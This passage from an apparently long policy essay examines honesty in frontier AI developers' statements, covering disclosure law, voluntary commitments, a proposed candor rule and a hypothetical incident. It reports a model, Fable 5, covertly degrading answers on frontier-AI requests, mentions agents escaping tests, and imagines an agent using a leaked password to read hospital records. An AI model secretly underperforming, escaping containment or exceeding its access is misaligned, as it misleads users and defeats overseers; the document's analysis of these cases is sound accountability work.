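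The clearest sign of self-censorship is that Amodei described the administration's political motives to his staff but not in public. Fear of retaliation is a fair excuse for that silence, but a weaker one for calling the June order on Fable 5 a "misunderstanding", because Anthropic could have described the disagreement neutrally or left it unexplained.

### The June 30 Commerce letter

The letter that ended the export controls on Fable 5 gave the government a continuing hold over Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments that Commerce Secretary Lutnick attributed to the company:

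- to look for security risks and address them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The letter doesn't define such a change or promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal. The specific terms of the commitments are secret. Lutnick had reserved a similar right in a June 26 letter that let some organizations use Mythos 5 again.

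No public evidence shows that Commerce has used this power to influence what Anthropic says. But anyone drafting a critical statement at Anthropic now has to consider whether officials might treat it as a change in circumstances. Because the terms are secret, customers and legislators also cannot check whether the company has kept its commitments. If Anthropic is not free to publish the terms, it should say that the return of Fable 5 is conditional whenever it describes the matter as resolved.

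Spencer Fane suggests that customers protect themselves by contract. A customer can ask a developer to state that its models face no pending or threatened export order, and to promise prompt notice if that changes. A clause like this might have required Anthropic to warn customers on the afternoon of June 12, when officials first asked it to withdraw the models.

### What the government can make a company disclose

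The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak, as well as laws that silence them. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to disclose a plain fact about its own product. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under the ruling, a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts also allow such requirements for other purposes, such as protecting health.

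The Court refused to apply this lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The notice was not about the centers' own services, and the Court considered abortion a controversial topic. It added that it was not questioning ordinary health and safety warnings.

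In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against part of another California law, which required large social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought this requirement forced the companies to take positions on contested political questions, so the state needed a much stronger justification.

Under these cases, a rule requiring Larkfield to publish how many of 2,000 attacks got past its filter is fairly safe from legal challenge, while a rule requiring it to explain whether its model threatens democracy would be much harder to defend. SB 53's requirements fall between the two. Test results are facts, but a developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion on a disputed subject. California can answer that the developer writes its own assessment and may reach any conclusion it honestly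 holds.

Developers can object that disclosure would destroy trade secrets. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring AI companies to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The argument is stronger for the sources of training data, which a competitor could copy, than for a count of failed safety tests.

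The risk of retaliation gives companies another argument against compulsory disclosure. In a separate case about executive orders, the Institute for Justice (2026) argues that disclosure requirements violate the First Amendment when they create too great a risk of official retaliation. By this reasoning, a law that sends incident reports to an official who has just punished the company would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one that sends them to an independent agency.

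### Lobbying and public debate

Unlike the other obstacles, the protection for lobbying can shield a misleading statement from legal penalties. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had paid for a publicity campaign against truckers and disguised its source. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to efforts to influence legislation, even when they were deceptive, and courts have since extended the principle to some other kinds of claim. If a Larkfield lobbyist tells a senator that a testing bill is unnecessary because the safeguards "held", a competitor or customer would find it very hard to sue over the statement.

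The protection does not cover every false statement. The Court wrote in 1972 that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" are not protected in court proceedings, and in 1985 it held that a person can be liable for deliberate libel in a letter to the president. Section 1001 still applies to deliberate lies to federal agencies.

Public statements are harder to classify because customers and legislators both read them. When critics attacked conditions in its suppliers' factories, Nike defended itself in press releases and letters, and an activist sued it under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is now using against OpenAI. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that Nike's statements could count as commercial speech because they were factual claims about its own operations, made to potential customers. Misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection.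 The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. OpenAI's assurances about secure testing are similar, since they were also factual claims about its own operations.

### Does liability make companies say less?

Penalties for misleading statements may also discourage honest ones. Suppose a Larkfield executive wants to say on a podcast that the next model might help terrorists build a weapon. If the remark has a 2% chance of leading to an investigation that costs $5 million in legal fees, the expected cost is $100,000, even if the company is certain to win. Larkfield gains almost nothing from the interview, so its lawyer will advise her to avoid the subject.

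Some evidence from securities law supports this worry. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that technology companies issued more forecasts after a 1995 act protected forward-looking statements.

SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith makes an honest executive much less likely to lose a case, but Larkfield still has to pay for the investigation.

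Liability for misleading statements also mostly discourages reassurance. People rarely sue because a company's warning was too gloomy, but false reassurance can lead them to buy a product or vote against a bill. If a law against misleading statements makes Larkfield replace "our safeguards held" with the number of failures, readers are better off.

The most effective way to keep developers from escaping liability by saying nothing is to require some disclosures, as SB 53 does for summaries of risk assessments. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus were franker than those in the company's blog posts, which suggests that combining required disclosure with liability works.

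Compulsory reporting doesn't cover interviews, where the public can learn more from an executive's rough guess than from a cautious document. Legislators could protect predictions labeled as personal estimates unless the speaker knew they were false or misleading. Companies would probably use this protection for optimistic predictions too, but it would not cover claims about past events, such as "our safeguards held".

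## What would make honesty commitments checkable

Laws on misleading statements do not cover many of the statements developers make in a crisis, so the public also depends on developers' voluntary promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, contains one of the more explicit promises. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and intends these reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". It also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

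OpenAI said in September that it would set a standard for disclosing incidents like the one on the German wiki. Both companies, along with Google and 13 others, had earlier made commitments to the White House. The first seven companies signed these in July 2023.

| Promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports will be "direct, candid, and informative" | Whether a report appeared, but not whether it matches what staff believe |
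| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | The dates |
| Anthropic will "aim to minimize redactions" | Very little without the full report |
| Anthropic will not use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns | The contracts, if former employees share them |
| White House signatories will report their models' limitations | Whether a company lists any, but not whether the list is complete |
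| White House signatories commit to "advancing privacy" | Nothing definite, because the phrase sets no standard |

Anthropic's promise of candor applies only to its Risk Reports, so it did not cover the company's June 12 statement on Fable 5 or its statements about the Pentagon. The promise seems to have had some effect within the reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses disclosed in the August 2026 edition, including one in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them, but readers cannot tell what that edition left out.

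It is easier to hold a company to a precise promise. In an October 2024 entry in its online policy history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The breach was trivial, but nobody could dispute it because the promise included a number. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months.

### Scoring the White House commitments

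Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or pays outsiders who find flaws. Two researchers independently scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

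The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but OpenAI, despite its top score, got no point for reporting its models' limitations.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

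A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company could guard its weights well and publish nothing about it. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The main weakness for judging candor is that a company can earn a point for publishing a safety evaluation even if its account of the results is misleading.

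Wang and colleagues blame much of the difficulty on vague wording. They recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show that a company has met it, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a newer scorecard with a broader focus on safety, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that let customers add their own safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can rewrite a promise and truthfully say it is keeping the current version. The index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course.

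### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

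Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, politics in Washington had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. On the last point, a RAND report described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

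Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Outsiders can hardly check whether those conditions hold, because they would have to compare the unreleased models of several companies. In April Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

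The old promise to pause was harder to check than it looked. If Anthropic's own staff could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, outsiders had little chance of proving that a pause was due. But the promise gave critics a clear standard to cite. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further.

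The same center organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers include people who rarely agree about AI, from safety researchers to accelerationists (who want AI built as fast as possible). More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

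Anthropic published the new policy in February with its reasons and left the old versions online, so it is mostly unfair to say it made the change "quietly". But the announcement never uses the word "pause", so someone who read only the announcement could have missed that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic has also published marked-up comparisons for the three later revisions but not for this one, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. A candid announcement would have begun by saying that Anthropic no longer promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

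According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei wrote on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. So the company can slow down without a standing promise to do so. Customers can see whether a new model goes on sale, but not whether training and internal use have also slowed.

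### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it secretly made the model's answers worse on requests about building frontier AI models, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card, where it wrote that the limits "will not be visible to the user". Willison reproduces the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. By contrast, when a user asked for help with a dangerous biology or hacking task, Fable 5 visibly handed the request to a weaker model.

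According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of requests, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The company wanted to avoid helping rivals that might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.

The disclosure was accurate, but an affected user received a deliberately weakened answer that looked like the best the model could produce. An academic measuring how well Fable 5 could build AI training software might have unknowingly published a score that was too low. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes researcher Nathan Lambert calling the policy "appalling" and former White House adviser Dean Ball calling it "secret sabotage". Safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected.

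By June 11 Anthropic had apologized and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to a weaker model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while it could launch a hidden one quickly and aim it more narrowly. The company called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

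The episode is mildly encouraging about the value of disclosure. Because Anthropic had described the practice somewhere in public, outsiders found it within hours and got it changed within days. If the company had left out that passage, affected users might have had no way to find out about the practice.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now opens with a changelog that records the switch. This is good practice, but the entry comes after one about American spelling. The card also no longer contains the original passage, so readers who want to see it have to rely on bloggers' copies.

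### A candor rule

A frontier developer that wanted outsiders to be able to check its honesty could adopt a rule like this:

1. **Scope.** The rule covers everything the company, its executives or its spokespeople tell the public or officials about its models' risks, safeguards and incidents, and about its dealings with governments.
2. **Standard.** No statement may leave its likely audience with a false picture of anything that matters to the decision they face.
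3. **Evidence.** Before publishing, the writer records the basis for each factual claim, any contrary evidence, and who was asked.
4. **Correction.** The company corrects a materially misleading statement within two working days, in the place where it first appeared.
5. **Log.** The company lists every correction and policy change publicly, most important first, and keeps the old wording online.
6. **Withholding.** If the company leaves out a material fact, it tells readers that it is withholding something and why, unless the law forbids even that.
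7. **Outside checker.** An independent reviewer can see the evidence records and the logs behind them, and publishes its findings twice a year.
8. **Staff.** Any employee can object to a statement, inside the company or to the checker, without retaliation.

Consumer-deception law is a better model for the scope of a candor rule than SB 53, because it is not limited to catastrophic risk. Adding officials and legislators to the protected audience would cover the statements about the Pentagon and Fable 5. Charnock and colleagues would also have developers disclose how their internal models perform on standard tests, how much of the company's internal computing those models use, which uses are prohibited and roughly how many employees have access. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes a second prospectus about risks to everyone else.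 A broad scope will make executives more guarded in interviews unless the rule exempts guesses they label as personal. A company could evade the rule by having a trade group or an unnamed source make the claim, so the rule should also cover statements the company asks others to make.

Securities law provides most of a standard for judging omissions, and Anthropic has written a similar one. It counts a Risk Report as significantly redacted if the missing information is something "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important". Replacing the researcher with a customer or a legislator would make the standard general, and this version would have flagged the omission of the exploit code from Anthropic's June 12 statement. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a moral argument for going further with users. Lange argues that a company owes candor, including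 about material changes, to people who use its assistant for months, because they come to depend on a company that can change the assistant at will and whose choices they cannot inspect. Fable 5's hidden limits would violate that duty, but the argument does not extend to legislators, who may never use the product.

Applying the standard takes judgment, and reviewers will disagree. Wang and colleagues' scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of much simpler questions. A company could also defend a half-truth by imagining an expert reader who already knew the missing fact. To prevent this, the writer should name the statement's audience before drafting it.

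**Evidence.** The Federal Trade Commission already expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If OpenAI had needed a written basis for "highly isolated" in July, someone would have had to ask the people who handled the earlier escapes. Opponents could demand such records in a lawsuit and use them against the company, which gives managers a reason to pass on bad news by phone. Recording who was asked makes this harder, because reviewers could see whether someone relevant had been left out.

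**Correction.** Anthropic gives itself 30 days to discuss an internal model's risks after it decides that its Risk Reports should cover the model. The SEC's deadline for reporting cyberattacks also starts only when the company decides that the rule applies, so a company can gain time under either rule by delaying the decision. A stricter rule would start the clock when an employee responsible for the subject has the evidence. That might have led to the disclosure of the Fable 5 exploit code well before June 30. The drawback is that a few hurried corrections will be wrong.

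Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and to log the differences. If that promise had covered press statements, the log would have exposed the company's unmarked edit to its June 12 statement. A log takes little work to keep, but a company can bury an important change among typo corrections or call it a clarification, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness Framework. Listing the most important changes first and keeping the old text online would let readers judge the changes for themselves.

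**Withholding.** Anthropic lists four reasons for redacting a Risk Report (legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy) but reserves the right to use others. A candor rule should allow only the listed reasons. On June 12, that rule would have required Anthropic to mention the officials' request that afternoon or give its reason for withholding something. A company that admits it is withholding a fact can tip off a competitor or an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this harm, such as publishing after a short delay, summarizing instead of giving exact figures, or sending the details privately to regulators. A company could still abuse the rule by labeling an embarrassing fact a security risk, and only someone who has seen the fact could detect this.

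Anthropic's policy describes an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company who receives a nearly complete Risk Report and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer must assess whether the redactions were justified. But Anthropic requires a review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that could greatly accelerate research. In February, it said its models did not yet require one. In April, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request reviews and approve the reviewers.

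Anthropic's reviewer gets the company's report and some answers to questions, but has no guaranteed access to the underlying logs. The METR and Redwood investigators learned much more from OpenAI's transcripts, but only about a single week. A useful checker could pick statements at random and request all the records behind them. Such checks would cost money and increase the risk of leaks. A company could still choose a friendly checker, so someone outside management should appoint the checker, and the contract should guarantee the checker's right to publish criticism.

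SB 53 protects some safety employees who report catastrophic dangers. Anthropic goes further by letting any employee report breaches of its policy anonymously and promising protection from retaliation, but a misleading press release does not necessarily breach that policy. If an engineer could object to the release itself, the company might learn about a half-truth before a reporter did. Staff should also be able to object after publication, because a manager could keep likely objectors away from the draft. Some objections will be mistaken and will still take time to answer.

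### One incident, three statements

Suppose Larkfield's monitoring team finds on a Tuesday morning that an AI agent in an internal test has used a leaked password to enter a hospital's appointment system. Six hours later, the team has shut the agent down but has not checked what it read. By Friday, the logs show that it read 1,200 patients' records and also entered a clinic's system. After 30 days, the total is 1,450 records, and Larkfield has also learned that the agent set off an alert 12 days before the break-in. An engineer asked to stop the test, but a manager let it continue.

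| Time | True but misleading | Candid |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours | "We noticed unusual activity during a test and stopped it. We have no evidence of harm to patients." | "One of our agents broke into a hospital's appointment system. We have shut it down. We don't yet know whether it read patients' records, and we will report again by Friday at noon." |
| Three days | "We have found no sign that anyone has published or sold patients' data." | "The agent read 1,200 patients' records. We have found no sign that anyone has published or sold them. It also entered a clinic's system, which we did not know on Tuesday. We won't name either organization until it has told its patients." |
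| Thirty days | "We have finished our investigation and added safeguards that would have prevented this incident." | "The agent read 1,450 records, not 1,200. It had set off an alert 12 days earlier. An engineer asked us to stop the test, and we let it continue. On-call engineers can now stop any test themselves." |

On Tuesday, Larkfield has "no evidence of harm" only because nobody has looked. The evidence record would show this, because the writer would have nobody to name as having checked the patients' records. The candid version requires no further investigation, but it commits Larkfield to a deadline. If the logs take longer to read, the company should post a new date on Friday.

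Friday's misleading statement addresses publication and sale, but patients mostly want to know whether the agent saw their records. Any reviewer who identifies patients as the audience should notice that the statement doesn't tell them this. The candid version withholds the organizations' names and gives a reason that applies only temporarily.

The 30-day statement is the hardest for outsiders to recognize as misleading, because its claim about new safeguards may be entirely true. But the engineer could object to it, and the checker could find the alert in the logs. Candor is also riskiest in this statement, because the hospital's lawyers will quote "we let it continue" in court.

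### The case against

A frontier developer could handle the paperwork. If Larkfield makes 400 covered statements a year and each takes three hours to document and review, the work would take 1,200 hours, or about two-thirds of one employee's working year. The same process could overwhelm a ten-person start-up, which is a good reason to limit the rule to frontier developers. Lawsuits would cost the company more because the evidence records would help its opponents, and no voluntary rule can prevent this.

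Review could also delay urgent warnings. Suppose attackers are stealing passwords from 500 Larkfield customers an hour. If the company spent three hours reviewing its warning to change passwords, attackers would steal passwords from another 1,500 customers. The rule should therefore let the company publish a warning immediately and complete the evidence record within a day. Warning customers immediately would also preserve some of the credibility that experiments suggest companies gain by disclosing bad news first. Reassurances should have to wait for the record, because people who believe a false reassurance may stop protecting themselves.

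The most serious objection is that a voluntary rule binds only companies that already want to be honest. A customer who compares Larkfield's log of 40 corrections with a rival's empty page may well buy from the rival. Anthropic made a similar argument for dropping its promise to pause. The argument is weaker for candor. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind, but one that admits its agents escaped a test gives regulators a reason to question every other developer, although the company that speaks first still bears most of the embarrassment.

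Legislators could reduce that disadvantage by requiring every frontier developer to keep evidence records, publish a log and give a checker access. These requirements mostly concern facts about a company's own conduct, so they should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge.

Even a voluntary rule has some legal force once a company advertises it. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could treat a broken candor promise the same way. The company might repeal the rule just before it becomes inconvenient. This would be harder if the company had to give 90 days' notice of any change and apply the old rule to incidents that began under it. Larkfield could also write the rule into its contracts, so that a customer could sue over a breach.
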